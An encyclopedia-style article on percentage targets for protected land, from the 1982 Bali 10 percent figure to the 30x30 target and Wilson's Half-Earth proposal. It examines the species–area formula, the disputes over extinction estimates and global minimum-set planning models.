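# Land set-asides for nonhuman life, from the 30x30 target to the Half-Earth proposal

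## Protected areas and percentage targets

A protected area is a defined place dedicated, by law or other effective means, to the long-term conservation of nature. National parks are the best-known kind, but the term also covers small reserves around a single cave and whole farmed valleys. Since the early 1980s conservationists, and later governments, have expressed their overall goal as a percentage of the Earth's land and, more recently, of its seas. In December 2022 governments adopted the current target, known as 30x30, of conserving at least 30 percent of each by 2030. Half-Earth, which the American biologist Edward O. Wilson proposed in 2016, would go further and reserve half of the planet's surface for nature. Coverage, the percentage that governments report as protected or conserved, was about 18 percent of land and 10 percent of sea in May 2026.

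Such a percentage is a reserved share, meaning a fraction of a resource that people set aside for beneficiaries who cannot claim or defend it themselves. Here the beneficiaries are mostly wild animals and plants, but people also get water, tourist income and recreation from the same places, and governments have usually listed those benefits among their reasons for protecting land.

### What a protected area is

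Many governments use the definition of a protected area from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments and private conservation groups. Dudley's *Guidelines for Applying Protected Area Management Categories* defines it as a place with clear boundaries that is recognised and dedicated through law or other effective means, and managed to conserve nature over the long term.

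Within that definition the rules on the ground vary enormously. IUCN sorts protected areas into six categories, one of them split in two, according to what the managers are trying to achieve:

- Ia, strict nature reserve: managers limit visits and every other human use, to protect wildlife or sometimes geology.
- Ib, wilderness area: usually large and little modified, with no permanent or significant settlement.
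- II, national park: large natural areas that protect whole ecological processes and also receive visitors.
- III, natural monument: one particular feature, such as a cave, a sea mount or an ancient grove.
- IV, habitat or species management area: land that managers run for a particular species or habitat, often with regular intervention.
- V, protected landscape or seascape: places that owe their character to people and nature acting on each other over a long time, often through farming.
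- VI, protected area with sustainable use of natural resources: mostly natural land where people harvest some resources at a low, non-industrial level.

A protected area's name is a poor guide to its IUCN category. The Lake District National Park in England, which has villages and sheep farms, is in category V. IUCN classifies who runs an area separately from its category. A government agency, a private owner, an indigenous people or local community, or several of these together may run an area of any category. The main aim has to apply to at least three quarters of the area.

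People have long disagreed about how much land the term "protected area" should include. A conference in London in 1933 agreed on four kinds of reserve. By 1978 IUCN had ten, including one for land that produced timber, water and pasture, where conservation mainly supported the economic use. When it revised the system in 2008, IUCN asked its members whether the term should cover any land that happens to help wildlife or only land managed for that purpose. Most opinion favoured the narrower definition, so well-run forests and military training areas fell outside it, even if many species lived in them.

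Governments have since counted some of that land under another category. In 2010 they included "other effective area-based conservation measures" (OECMs) in an international target, but they didn't agree on a definition until 2018. An OECM is a place outside protected areas whose management conserves biodiversity over the long term, whatever its main purpose. For example, an army may keep ploughs, builders and the public out of a training ground for its own reasons, and rare birds may breed there as a result. If they do, and the arrangement looks likely to last, the government can report the ground as an OECM.

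In theory, a protected area qualifies by its purpose and an OECM by its results. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consolidated guidance notes for the targets of the Kunming-Montreal Biodiversity Framework* include the 2018 definition, but a few lines later they call for managers of both kinds of place to have biodiversity as their primary objective, a condition an army could not meet. A government deciding what to report can therefore cite the same document for a strict reading or a loose one.

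### The treaty and its institutions

The treaty behind the targets is the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), which governments signed at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and which came into force in December 1993. It has 196 members, not including the United States. Its three aims are to conserve biological diversity, to use it sustainably, and to share fairly the benefits that come from genetic resources. Article 8, which *Nature Needs Half* (Locke 2013) quotes at length, commits each member to establish a system of protected areas, but only "as far as possible and as appropriate", and it sets no percentage.

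The percentages come from the Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of member states that makes decisions under the treaty. It normally meets every two years and works by consensus, so a target must be acceptable to nearly every government. A government that misses a target faces no penalty under the treaty.

Each member must also write a national biodiversity strategy and action plan setting out its own targets and how it plans to reach them. The Convention on Biological Diversity guidance describes the 30 percent as a global figure, and no country is obliged to protect 30 percent of its own territory. The national plans could therefore add up to less than the global target, even if each is reasonable on its own terms.

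Calculating the total requires a list of protected areas. IUCN began to computerise its records of them in 1981. The UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre now runs the world database of protected areas and publishes it with IUCN on the Protected Planet website. Governments supply most of the entries. The centre also records OECMs and had 7,488 of them in June 2026.

### The percentages since 1982

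| Year | Share | Who put it forward | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | About 10 percent of land | Organisers of the World National Parks Congress, Bali | Suggestion |
| 1987 | About 12 percent of land | World Commission on Environment and Development (the Brundtland commission) | Call to "at least" triple the protected area; others worked out the 12 |
| 2010 | 17 percent of land, 10 percent of coasts and seas | CBD member states, Nagoya (Aichi Target 11) | Adopted, for 2020 |
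| 2016 | 50 percent of the planet's surface | E. O. Wilson (Half-Earth) | Proposal |
| 2022 | At least 30 percent of land and 30 percent of sea | CBD member states, Montreal (Target 3) | Adopted, for 2030 |

The two oldest figures are less firmly established than later citations suggest. *A Review of Evidence for Area-Based Conservation Targets* (Woodley, Locke and colleagues, 2019) traces the 10 percent target to the Bali congress, and a contemporary account partly supports this. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The world's national parks fall on hard times*, the congress's co-chairman, Kenton Miller, proposed a network that would cover 10 percent of every ecological region on land by 1992. But when McNeely and Miller published the resulting action plan the following spring, in *IUCN, National Parks, and Protected Areas*, the objective called for a network "exemplifying" all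 the regions and included no number.

The 10 percent figure had moved into the commentary, where McNeely and Miller explained how they got it. Nine countries of more than 20,000 square kilometres, among them Austria, Bhutan and Tanzania, had already protected over 10 percent of their land. Others had passed 5 percent, and Egypt, Iraq and Vietnam had protected nothing. From this they concluded that "somewhere around 10%" might be a "reasonably optimistic" figure for many countries. They based it on what the more willing governments had already done and did not calculate what species need. They acknowledged that although biologists could show that less habitat means fewer species, how much land a society gives up was a question "as much political as biological".

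The 12 percent figure has a similar history. In the United Nations' *Our Common Future*, the Brundtland commission reported that countries managed nearly 4 percent of the Earth's land explicitly for conservation, and that this area would have to be "at least tripled" to make up a representative sample of the world's ecosystems. Tripling 4 percent gives 12 percent, though the commission's chapter on species doesn't state that figure. Locke writes that the goal became 10 or 12 percent "depending on who did the math".

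The Open Education Alberta textbook chapter *How Much Is Enough?* is harsher, and finds no justification for the tripling beyond a general wish to balance development and protection. That is a little unfair, since the commission gave a reason (the representative sample) and appealed to a consensus of professional opinion. But its footnote for that consensus cites the proceedings of the Bali congress, which McNeely and Miller edited, so the 1987 figure adds little independent support to the 1982 one.

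Both figures were also meant only to protect a representative sample, with some of each ecosystem. Such a sample may be too small to sustain its animals for centuries, especially large carnivores, which need a lot of room. Woodley and colleagues point out that the early targets did not require species to persist. Conservation biologists in the 1990s asked for much more: populations of every native species in their natural abundance, working processes such as fire and the movement of water, and the capacity to withstand environmental change. People who want all of this will arrive at a larger percentage than people who want a sample, even if they agree on all the biology, and this difference in purpose explains much of the gap between 10 percent and 50 percent.

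Woodley and colleagues write that governments set the 2010 figures of 17 and 10 percent "arbitrarily", as an interim step they considered achievable. Locke had already written that the figures came with no scientific rationale and no longer-term goal to measure them against. The two judgements are not independent, because Locke is an author of both works and campaigns for protecting half. But other conservation scientists also seem dissatisfied. In a 2018 survey of members of the Society for Conservation Biology, 72 percent of the 363 respondents agreed that 17 and 10 percent were inadequate, though people who felt strongly may have been more likely to reply.

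The proposal to protect half the Earth predates Wilson's book. The ecologists Eugene and Howard Odum wrote in 1972 that planners would be prudent to preserve 50 percent of the total environment in a natural state, and a wilderness congress in Mérida, Mexico, called for protecting at least half in 2009. Wilson added an argument based on the species–area relationship, the tendency of larger areas to hold more species. Governments adopted a 30 percent target in 2022. Woodley and colleagues, who reviewed the research in 2019, treated 30 percent as a minimum and concluded that no single percentage is correct.

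### Who takes part

Only states make decisions at the COP. Scientists and campaigners speak there for other species, and they adjust what they say to what they think governments will accept. Locke describes delegates in Mérida who were enthusiastic about protecting half and were then told by colleagues at home that the figure was right but nobody would take them seriously. He calls this self-censorship and complains that negotiators ask what humans are willing to spare instead of what nature needs.

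People who live on or beside protected land bear much of the burden, and IUCN acknowledges that they may lose rights, land or access to resources. Conservationists have known this since at least 1982. The Christian Science Monitor reported that delegates to a congress in Bali that year heard that many rural people in poor countries saw parks as taking away their firewood, water and cropland. The congress voted unanimously for an unenforceable recommendation urging governments and aid agencies to help people disadvantaged by parks. The guidance on the 2022 target goes further on paper by calling for the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities, and for a fair division of costs and benefits.

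These people have often had little power, but they can protest, vote, go to court, or move in and plant crops, as the United Nations' Brundtland commission found Kenyan farmers doing on park land in the 1980s. Animals can't do any of this. An elephant that leaves a park may flatten a field, but it cannot offer to stay inside in return for more land, or hold out for a better offer. What other species receive depends on what people want, either for the animals' sake or for their own. The Brundtland commission relied heavily on the second motive. In its chapter on species, it mentioned ethics and beauty briefly and wrote at length about medicines, crop genes and irrigation water.

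### Four questions about a reserved share

Disputes over these targets tend to run together several questions that need different evidence.

Ecological theory and planning models can be used to work out how large the protected share should be once someone has said what it is for, which is partly an ethical matter. Negotiating records are evidence only of why governments settled on the number they did.

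Governments and the monitoring centre base their official counts on definitions of what qualifies toward the target. A country that counts only protected areas in categories I and II will report a very different figure from one that also counts farmed landscapes and army ranges.

The value of protected land depends on where it is. Maps of species and ecoregions (large areas, each with its own characteristic community of species) can show whether reserves are in the places that matter. Comparisons with similar unprotected land can show whether the protected places were ever in danger. McNeely and Miller insisted in 1983 that the protected share "must be the right 10%". A quarter of a century later, IUCN observed that governments had put many reserves in mountains, ice fields and tundra, where few people live. Locke notes that protecting all of Antarctica would raise the global percentage considerably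 without helping tigers.

Evidence on whether protection holds comes from records of enforcement, eviction and legal change, and from comparisons of what has happened inside and outside the boundaries over time. In 1987 a United Nations commission estimated that well under 5 percent of the world's tropical forests were protected, and added that many of the parks in those forests existed only on paper.

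## The species–area argument for reserving half

Edward Wilson's main reason for choosing half in *Half-Earth* was ecological. In *A Biologist’s Manifesto for Preserving Life on Earth*, Wilson (2017) wrote that reserving half would stabilise more than 80 percent of species and bring life on Earth into a "safe zone". He also thought that people would work harder for a large, clear goal than for gradual improvement.

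Wilson's proposed rules were looser than the word "reserve" suggests. He told Hance (2017), of the environmental news site Mongabay, that undisturbed parks were best, but that nobody would have to move or give up property, and that people could hunt and fish in some places. Two social scientists quoted in *Could We Set Aside Half the Earth for Nature?* (Hance 2016) still expected forced removals. In *Saving Half the Planet for Nature Isn't As Crazy As It Seems* (Worrall 2016), Wilson said that the American scheme of national natural landmarks could be one step toward half, and that it neither changed ownership nor restricted use of the land. At sea, he wanted to end all fishing beyond the waters that coastal nations control.

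These concessions make the plan easier to accept, but they weaken the ecological case for it. Wilson assumed in his calculation that the reserved half would be intact habitat, which a working ranch with landmark status may not be.

### Nature Needs Half

Between the Odum brothers' recommendation and Wilson's book, other conservation biologists reached a similar fraction by a different method. In 1994 Reed Noss and Allen Cooperrider concluded that most regions would have to protect between 25 and 75 percent of their land, or 50 percent on average, to keep their species and ecological processes. Harvey Locke's campaign, Nature Needs Half, relies on such regional studies. Locke cites a 2004 plan for a mountain region on the Canada–United States border. The planners listed the ecosystems, rare plants and animals they wanted to keep and found that they needed 49.7 percent of the region, not counting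 land for wide-ranging mammals to move through. He also cites a review of 222 published targets, in which those based on evidence about species and vegetation averaged nearly three times those based on policy.

An average of 50 percent across a range of 25 to 75 means that some regions need far less than half and others far more. Locke accepts this and prefers the word "half" to "50 percent" because the number might suggest a mathematical formula that works everywhere. Wilson, by contrast, did use a formula, and had helped develop the theory behind his use of it.

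### From islands to reserves

In the 1960s Wilson and the ecologist Robert MacArthur developed the theory of island biogeography, which explains why some islands hold more species than others. New species keep arriving from the mainland, and species already on the island keep dying out. As the island fills up, fewer arrivals are new to it and more species are present that could die out, so the number of species settles where arrivals and extinctions balance. That number is lower on remote islands, which receive fewer arrivals, and on small islands, where populations are small enough for a single storm or disease to wipe out.

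Conservationists apply the same reasoning to a forest surrounded by farmland. If people clear most of the forest, the remnant at first holds more species than it can support, then loses species until it reaches a new balance. Wilson's percentages refer to the species that can persist after this loss.

The formula he used is older than the theory. According to *Power Through or Keep Looking?*, naturalists have explored the relationship between area and species mathematically since the 1850s, and the literature now contains at least 23 versions. The usual one is

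S = cA^z

where S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and the exponent z sets how fast the number of species rises with area. If z is 0.25, an island needs sixteen times the area to hold twice as many species.

To estimate what happens when habitat shrinks, ecologists divide the formula for the remaining area by the formula for the original area. The constant c cancels, which leaves

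share of species kept = (remaining area ÷ original area)^z

Wilson set z at about 0.25, which means taking the fourth root of the fraction of habitat that remains. The fourth root of 0.5 is 0.84, so if half the habitat remains, about 84 percent of species persist and 16 percent die out. The table gives the results for other fractions and for a lower and a higher exponent.

| Habitat remaining | Species kept, z = 0.15 | Species kept, z = 0.25 | Species kept, z = 0.35 |
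|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 71 percent | 56 percent | 45 percent |
| 17 percent (the 2010 land target) | 77 percent | 64 percent | 54 percent |
| 30 percent (the 2022 target) | 83 percent | 74 percent | 66 percent |
| 50 percent (Half-Earth) | 90 percent | 84 percent | 78 percent |

Wilson's estimates of the share of species that would survive if half the habitat were kept varied between interviews, from "80 percent or so" to "between 80 and 90 percent", all close to the value in the middle column. For a tenth of the habitat, he said that about 50 percent of species would survive, slightly fewer than the formula gives. He named Madagascar, the Philippines and Brazil's Atlantic Forest as having already lost about nine tenths of their natural habitat.

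The E.O. Wilson Biodiversity Foundation's *Methodology* adds that if such places lost 10 percent of their remaining habitat, most or all of the surviving species would disappear. The species–area formula instead gives a loss of under 3 percent of those species. Perhaps the foundation meant losing the last 10 percent of the original habitat.

### No threshold at one half

Wilson asked himself, "Why not one-quarter or one-third?" and answered that larger reserves hold more ecosystems and more species. But this is true at every size, so it's equally a reason to prefer 60 percent to 50.

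Each additional percent of habitat protected saves slightly fewer species than the one before, with no abrupt change at one half or anywhere else on the curve. With z at 0.25, going from 10 to 11 percent of habitat saves an extra 1.4 percent of the original species, compared with 0.6 percent for going from 30 to 31 percent and 0.4 percent for going from 50 to 51 percent.

The formula also gives the share of habitat needed to keep a chosen share of species. Keeping 75 percent of species takes about 32 percent of the habitat, keeping 85 percent takes 52, keeping 90 percent takes 66, and keeping 95 percent takes 81. Half is therefore the right target only if losing about one species in six is acceptable. Wilson estimated that Earth has around 10 million species. If the formula applied to all of them, the "safe zone" would still involve about 1.6 million extinctions.

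Some defenders of percentage targets acknowledge that the number depends partly on values. Carroll and Noss (2022), in *How percentage‐protected targets can support positive biodiversity outcomes*, compare such targets to limits on carbon emissions. People choose an outcome, and scientists estimate the area it requires.

The formula may leave out a real threshold. Wilson wrote that the loss of one species can cause the loss of others, as when a fungus nearly wiped out the American chestnut and seven species of moth that fed on it vanished. He thought that at some point enough losses would make a whole ecosystem collapse, though he wrote that scientists had only begun to study when this happens. An unknown tipping point is a good reason to reserve more land than one otherwise would, but it doesn't justify stopping at 50 percent.

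The case for half therefore depends heavily on Wilson's second argument, that people need a victory. He wrote that they get little satisfaction from news of progress, just as a patient stays afraid while another cancer test could still come back positive. This is plausible, but his evidence was thin. He told Hance that the heads of many conservation organisations had welcomed the idea at an IUCN congress in Honolulu, and that almost nobody had disagreed with him face to face, but most people at that congress already worked in conservation. If the aim is a memorable goal, a third would probably also work about as well as a half.

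### Land outside the reserves

The table is calculated as if reserved land were the only habitat left. *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* lists this among the main limitations of the method, since some species also live outside the remaining natural habitat. Much unprotected land is still forest, desert or tundra, so the assumption gives odd results when applied to the present. If only the 18 percent of land now protected or conserved supported any species, the formula would give a long-run survival rate of about 65 percent, and roughly a third of land species would already be headed for extinction.

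Locke, by contrast, argues that many species are specialists that can't use altered land, although white-tailed deer, rats and pigeons thrive around people. Farmers kill or fence out animals that compete with their livestock, and people outside reserves put out fires and hold back floods that other species depend on. He thinks intensively farmed land has very little value for wildlife.

The number of species that a given reserved share would save therefore depends on how people use the rest of the land. If they ploughed or built on all of it, Wilson's assumption would be nearly right. If they used much of it lightly, reserving 30 percent might save more species than reserving 50 percent and farming the rest industrially.

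The formula also accounts only for habitat loss. Wilson himself listed invasive species, pollution and overharvesting among the other causes of extinction. Reserving Guam's forest, for example, would not have kept out the introduced snake he described, which wiped out nearly every songbird on the island.

### The exponent at continental scale

The ecologist Frank Preston derived the figure of 0.25 from an assumption about how individuals are spread among common and rare species, and Robert May later showed that a looser assumption gives about the same value. But Harte, Smith and Storch (2009) point out that observed species–area relationships vary widely with the habitat, the kind of organism and the size of the area.

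The size of the area matters most for a global target. *Modelling the species-area relationship using extreme value theory* (Borda-de-Água, Neves and colleagues, 2025) describes a curve with three phases. In small areas the number of species rises almost in proportion to area, so the exponent is close to 1. Over the middle range the exponent is lower, about 0.29 in the paper's main simulation. At the largest scales it rises back toward 1, because the expanding area extends beyond the ranges of the first species and into the ranges of entirely different ones.

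Real animals show the same steepening. Storch, Keil and Jetz, in *Universal species–area and endemics–area relationships at continental scales*, measured the exponent for birds, mammals and amphibians on five continents. It ranged from 0.15 (Australian birds) to 0.35 (Eurasian amphibians) in plots smaller than about 1.3 million square kilometres, and from 0.29 (North American birds) to 0.70 (Eurasian amphibians) in larger plots. With an exponent of 0.70, half the habitat keeps only 62 percent of species.

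The theory of island biogeography also applies imperfectly to the whole planet. An island that loses a bird species may regain it from the mainland, but the Earth has no outside source of species. Replacements have to evolve, and Wilson estimated the natural rate at about one new species a year for every million that exist.

Wilson's estimate of 84 percent would be reasonable if every region kept half of its own habitat, because the middle-range exponents would then be a better guide than the steep ones. The steep exponents describe what happens when the surviving habitat is one compact block, so the estimate would be much too high if people saved one half of a continent and cleared the other.

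### The dispute over counting extinctions

In *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011), the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell attacked the calculation itself. They started from a problem that had troubled ecologists for years. Estimates made this way are almost always much higher than the number of extinctions people observe. The usual explanation is "extinction debt", the idea that many species have survived the clearing of their habitat but have too few individuals left to last, and will die out later.

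He and Hubbell argued that most of this debt was a sampling error. If a frog lives in two valleys, a surveyor can record it in the first, but a developer has to clear both to exterminate it. Finding the first individual of a species takes less area, usually much less, than removing the last one. Ecologists who run the species–area curve backwards treat the two areas as equal. In Scientific American's *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*, Hubbell described this as assuming that any loss of population, however small, dooms the species.

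Using mapped forest plots and the ranges of American songbirds, the ecologists He and Hubbell found that the method could overestimate extinctions by more than 160 percent. If an error of that size applied to the table, the predicted loss under Half-Earth would shrink from 16 percent to about 6 percent. Reserving 30 percent would still lead to the loss of about 10 percent of species, a better result than Wilson hoped for from reserving half. The two ecologists warned readers against complacency and called extinction from habitat loss a real and growing threat.

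Chris Thomas and Mark Williamson replied in *Extinction and climate change* (2012), suggesting that the critics' own estimates were biased and their data unsuitable for calculating extinction risk. Henrique Pereira and colleagues objected that the result depends on where in a landscape the destruction happens. In *He and Hubbell reply* (2012), He and Hubbell agreed with Thomas and Williamson that species die out for many reasons besides habitat loss, but rejected Pereira's objection. Axelsen, Roll and colleagues (2013) then examined the mathematics and defended the backward calculation in a comment with the same title as the original paper. He and Hubbell maintained their position in their response, *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*.

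Pereira's objection has held up well. Keil, Storch and Jetz (2015), in *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss*, showed that the two methods describe different patterns of destruction. The backward calculation fits a region cleared from its edges inward, leaving a block of habitat in the middle, while He and Hubbell's method fits a region cleared from the centre outward, leaving a ring. Which pattern causes more extinctions depends on how the species' ranges are arranged, so the backward calculation can be too low as well as too high. Keil and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the claim that it is always too high.

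They also simulated both patterns, along with randomly scattered losses, for amphibians, birds and mammals in nine large regions. Clearing inward from the edges eliminated the most species, nearly in proportion to the area lost, and random losses eliminated the fewest. The pattern of loss affected the number of extinctions more than the average size of the species' ranges did, although small ranges are a well-known cause of extinction.

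These simulations, which make a scattered half look best, count only the species that lose all of their habitat at once. A scattered reserve system may start with a few individuals of almost every species and then lose many of those species, because small patches support small populations. Wilson therefore wanted large reserves, or small ones joined by corridors.

Both sides are still weakest on how many species die out later. If He and Hubbell are right that extinction debt is mostly an artefact, the observed losses are a fair guide and Wilson's curve is too pessimistic. If the debt is real, the immediate count understates the eventual losses. The two camps have since moved closer together. Hubbell and Pereira both worked with Borda-de-Água on the 2025 paper that connects the three-phase curve to a "first wave" of extinctions, the loss of species found only in the destroyed area.

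### Which half

The formula has no term for location, so it can't distinguish half a rainforest from half a desert. Pimm, Jenkins and Li (2018), in *How to protect half of Earth to ensure it protects sufficient biodiversity*, asked how much this matters. They were friendly critics. Stuart Pimm advised Wilson's foundation and had reviewed the book warmly in *Conservation* (2016), though he noted that Wilson wrote little about which ecosystems people could realistically save. Wilson commented on a draft of the 2018 paper.

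Careful choice can do much better than the formula. Pimm and colleagues cite earlier work showing that 85 percent of plant species live entirely within just over a third of the Earth's land, if planners pick the land to capture as many species as possible. The formula gives only 76 percent for a third. For plants, then, people could reach Wilson's goal without reserving half. (Other researchers have used maps of species to calculate how much land each one needs, with varying results.)

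Governments usually prefer to protect remote, cold or dry land, where relatively few species live. Pimm and colleagues tested what would happen if governments kept doing this until they had protected half the land. They took all existing protected areas, which covered 13.3 percent of ice-free land, and added the land with the lightest human footprint until the total reached 51.9 percent. They then compared this area with range maps for 5,311 mammals, 10,079 birds and 6,397 amphibians.

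This wild half missed many more species than a random half would. It almost completely left out 814 amphibian species, 13 percent of all amphibian species, compared with 108 expected by chance. For mammals, the figures were 165 and 11, and for birds, 186 and 20. One Asian warbler, *Abroscopus albogularis*, had about 11 percent of its range inside the reserved land, which covered more than half of the total area.

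Pimm and colleagues call the wild half "far from sufficient". That seems right for amphibians, but for mammals it depends on how much of its range a species needs protected. If 100 square kilometres and a tenth of the range are enough, the wild half protects 86 percent of mammal species, almost exactly the share Wilson promised. If a species needs half of its range protected, the figure falls to 31 percent. The right threshold presumably differs between species, and Pimm and colleagues don't claim that the ones they use are special.

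Existing reserves also did unexpectedly well at protecting mammals with ranges of less than 10 square kilometres. On average, about 40 percent of these species' range was protected, roughly three times what chance would give. Pimm and colleagues credit the many small reserves that people have created where such species are concentrated. Adding wild land until the total reached half improved on this only modestly.

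Mammals, birds and amphibians make up about 1 percent of described species, and no one has adequately mapped where insects live, though they may be 90 percent of all species. Pimm and colleagues doubt that large wild areas would protect the unmapped majority much better than the mapped species, because plants with small ranges are concentrated in the same places as animals with small ranges.

Brazil contains most of the Amazon basin, the largest species-rich wilderness on Earth, but the Amazon has relatively few species with small ranges. Brazil's small-ranged species live mainly in the coastal forests, as does much of the country's threatened wildlife. Many of these animals and plants are in small, isolated reserves in a heavily populated region. Land there is harder to protect than land in the Amazon, but a hectare in either place counts the same toward the goal of reserving half.

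## Models of how much land species need and whom it would displace

The species–area curve treats every hectare alike. Planners with maps of where species live can instead select specific land and then total its area. They divide the land into a grid, decide how much habitat each species should keep, and have a computer search for the smallest or cheapest set of squares that provides it. Modellers who have done this globally have arrived at totals ranging from about 20 to about 70 percent of the world's land. They used largely the same range maps, and much of the difference comes from what they required the selected land to provide.

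### The minimum-set problem

Suppose a small country is divided into five parcels of equal size and price. Species A lives in parcels 1 and 2, species B in parcels 2 and 3, and species C in parcels 4 and 5. If the government wants at least one parcel for each species, it needs to buy only two, parcel 2 for A and B and either 4 or 5 for C. Those two parcels make up 40 percent of the land.

If biologists decide that species A needs two parcels to survive, the government has to buy parcels 1 and 2, which also protects B, and one more for C, for a total of 60 percent of the country. If every species needs two parcels, it has to buy the whole country. Only the targets differ between the three cases, since the animals live in the same places in each.

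Existing parks can also raise the total. If an earlier government made parcel 3 a park, B is safe, but A and C still need a parcel each, so the country ends up protecting 60 percent of its land when 40 percent would have been enough. Prices can have the same effect. If parcel 2 costs three times as much as any other, buying parcels 1, 3 and 4 takes more land than buying 2 and 4 but costs less.

Planners call this the minimum-set problem. Neugarten, Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the planet’s critical areas for biodiversity and nature’s contributions to people*, state it in two lines:

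minimise Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ

subject to Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ Tⱼ for every species j

Here xᵢ is 1 if the planner selects parcel i and 0 if not, cᵢ is the cost of that parcel, rᵢⱼ is the amount of species j's habitat inside it, and Tⱼ is the target for that species. The first line adds up the costs of the selected parcels. The second requires those parcels to contain enough habitat to meet every species' target.

Global models usually measure the cost of conserving land by its area alone. Neugarten and colleagues considered using potential farm earnings and local economic output instead, but judged the data on both too poor a guide to cost. Allan, Possingham and colleagues (2022) also minimised area in *The minimum land area requiring conservation attention to safeguard biodiversity*, so their model treated a square of productive farmland the same as a square of tundra. When they tried two other measures of cost,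 the land their model selected overlapped by only 58 percent on average. A map from one of these models therefore shows only one of what are evidently many ways to meet the same targets.

### Choosing the targets

Both teams set their species targets using a rule from earlier models. A species with less than 1,000 square kilometres of habitat must keep all of it, and one with more than 250,000 must keep 10 percent. Between those sizes, the percentage falls linearly with the logarithm of the area, so a species with 10,000 square kilometres must keep about 62 percent. No species' target exceeds one million square kilometres.

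It's reasonable to protect a larger share of habitat for species that have less of it, but the numbers in the rule are conventions, and they produce some odd results. A species with 150,000 square kilometres of habitat must keep about 27,500, which is more than the 25,000 required for a species with 250,000. Allan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not be enough to keep every species alive, and that other modellers base their targets on extinction risk instead.

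They also required the estimate to include 17 percent of every ecoregion, a figure they took from Aichi Target 11 and described as arbitrary. An estimate meant to advise the next round of negotiations therefore relied partly on a number that diplomats had agreed on in 2010. The requirement can't have affected the total much, because most of the land was already included before the computer began searching for more.

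### Two estimates of 44 percent

Allan and colleagues began by including all existing protected areas (about 20.5 million square kilometres), all land with almost no human pressure (35.1 million) and all Key Biodiversity Areas (11.6 million), which are sites that specialists have identified as important for particular species or ecosystems. These areas overlap, and together they cover about 52 million square kilometres. The team then added 12.4 million to provide enough habitat for 35,561 species of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and freshwater crustaceans. The total was 64.7 million square kilometres, or 44 percent of the Earth's land.

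About four fifths of that total therefore depends on an assumption about what belongs in the plan, and the largest part of it is intact land. There are good reasons to include intact land, since large undisturbed areas support wide-ranging animals and the Amazon forest helps make its own rain. But meeting only the target for each species would take much less land. Earlier models that concentrated on species and ecosystems gave totals of about 20, 28 and 30 percent.

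Neugarten and colleagues also arrived at 44 percent, using very different criteria. They required enough habitat for 26,709 vertebrate species and 90 percent of the current supply of ten benefits that people get from nature, including pollination, flood control, grazing, timber and firewood. The benefits alone took 36 percent of the land. When Neugarten and colleagues limited the total to 30 percent, they could still meet every species target and 65 percent of the benefits, so the increase from 30 to 44 percent came from requiring more benefits.

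The two 44 percent estimates don't confirm each other, because one counts Antarctica and a great deal of empty northern land, while the other leaves out Antarctica and includes pasture and commercial forest close to towns. Neither team proposed turning all of that land into parks. Allan and colleagues called for "conservation attention", which covers anything from a strict reserve to sensible land-use policy. Neugarten and colleagues pointed out that strict protection would stop the grazing and logging that their plan is partly meant to sustain.

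Neugarten and colleagues ran their model again with every existing protected area and OECM included from the start. The land needed rose to 49 percent because many existing reserves contribute little to these targets. If governments keep those reserves and stop at 30 percent, even the best choice of new land would secure only 45 percent of the benefits.

### Estimates above and below

Most of these models leave out plants and insects. Modellers who included plants found that giving every species enough habitat to count as not threatened would take about 70 percent of the land. When they chose land only to protect species, the best 30 percent was enough for 81 percent of the species, so the remaining fifth accounted for more than half of that 70 percent. When they gave carbon storage and clean water the same weight as species, the best 30 percent was enough for only 58 percent of species.

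The estimates also grow as biologists learn more. Allan and colleagues used a 2019 list of 14,192 Key Biodiversity Areas. By September 2024 there were 16,596, according to *Extent, characteristics and policy applications of Key Biodiversity Areas*. The list is based on a small fraction of the world's species. Other researchers applied the criteria to 64,110 animals and plants and found that between 26 and 68 percent of land could qualify, depending on the size of the grid squares. They suspected that all land would eventually qualify if every species could be assessed. In that case, a model that automatically includes every such site would be useless for estimating how much land is enough.

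Some planners have left governments to choose how much land to protect. *Cost-effective priorities for the expansion of global terrestrial protected areas* combines seven earlier maps of biodiversity with a map of low human impact, and finds that about 38 percent of the land scores well on both. It then offers conservative, moderate and ambitious targets of 19, 26 and 43 percent of the land. Giving three targets is more candid than giving one, because readers can see that the level of ambition is an input.

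In *Model systems to elucidate minimum requirements for protected areas networks*, Wiersma, McMullin and Sleep (2019) argue that a vast number of papers have failed to produce a consistent answer to "how much to protect", and that no one can test the answers because continents can't be replicated for experiments. They used tree trunks as model landscapes instead. On each of 24 balsam firs in one Newfoundland forest, they divided a strip of bark into 20 blocks of ten by ten centimetres and recorded the lichens in each block. They then solved the minimum-set problem for each tree, finding the fewest blocks that together included all of its lichens at least once. Each tree needed between three and six blocks, or 15 to 30 percent of the strip.

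That is fairly consistent, but these were similar trees in a single stand. On 21 firs from across the wider region, where the strips had only ten blocks, the number of blocks needed ranged from two to six, or 20 to 60 percent. Trees with more species needed more blocks, and the number of species explained about half of the variation. If the same holds for real landscapes, which Wiersma and colleagues think likely but haven't shown, a percentage that is enough for Finland would be too low for Ecuador.

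### The Global Deal for Nature

The best-known plan for reaching half, *A Global Deal For Nature* (2019), sets percentage targets rather than solving a minimum-set problem. In it, Dinerstein, Vynne and colleagues proposed that governments formally protect 30 percent of the Earth by 2030 and manage another 20 percent as "climate stabilization areas". They built on a 2017 study in which several of them had sorted the world's 846 land ecoregions by how much was already protected and how much natural habitat was left. They found that 67 percent of the ecoregions could reach 30 percent protection.

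The additional 20 percent is mainly for storing carbon. Mongabay reported that it would consist largely of mangroves, peatlands, tundra and rainforest, where clearing or draining the land releases a lot of greenhouse gas, and that governments would count it as OECMs. The plan's stated aim was to keep global warming below 1.5 degrees. A government that accepted the argument about species but preferred to deal with carbon another way would have a reason to stop at 30 percent. The plan also relies on Indigenous peoples' lands, which by its estimate make up 37 percent of all remaining natural land.

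*Global human influence maps reveal clear opportunities in conserving Earth's remaining intact terrestrial ecosystems* compares four maps of human influence and finds that about half of the land surface has little of it, which is enough area for the Half-Earth proposal. But this is largely the same land that Pimm and colleagues found insufficient for protecting species.

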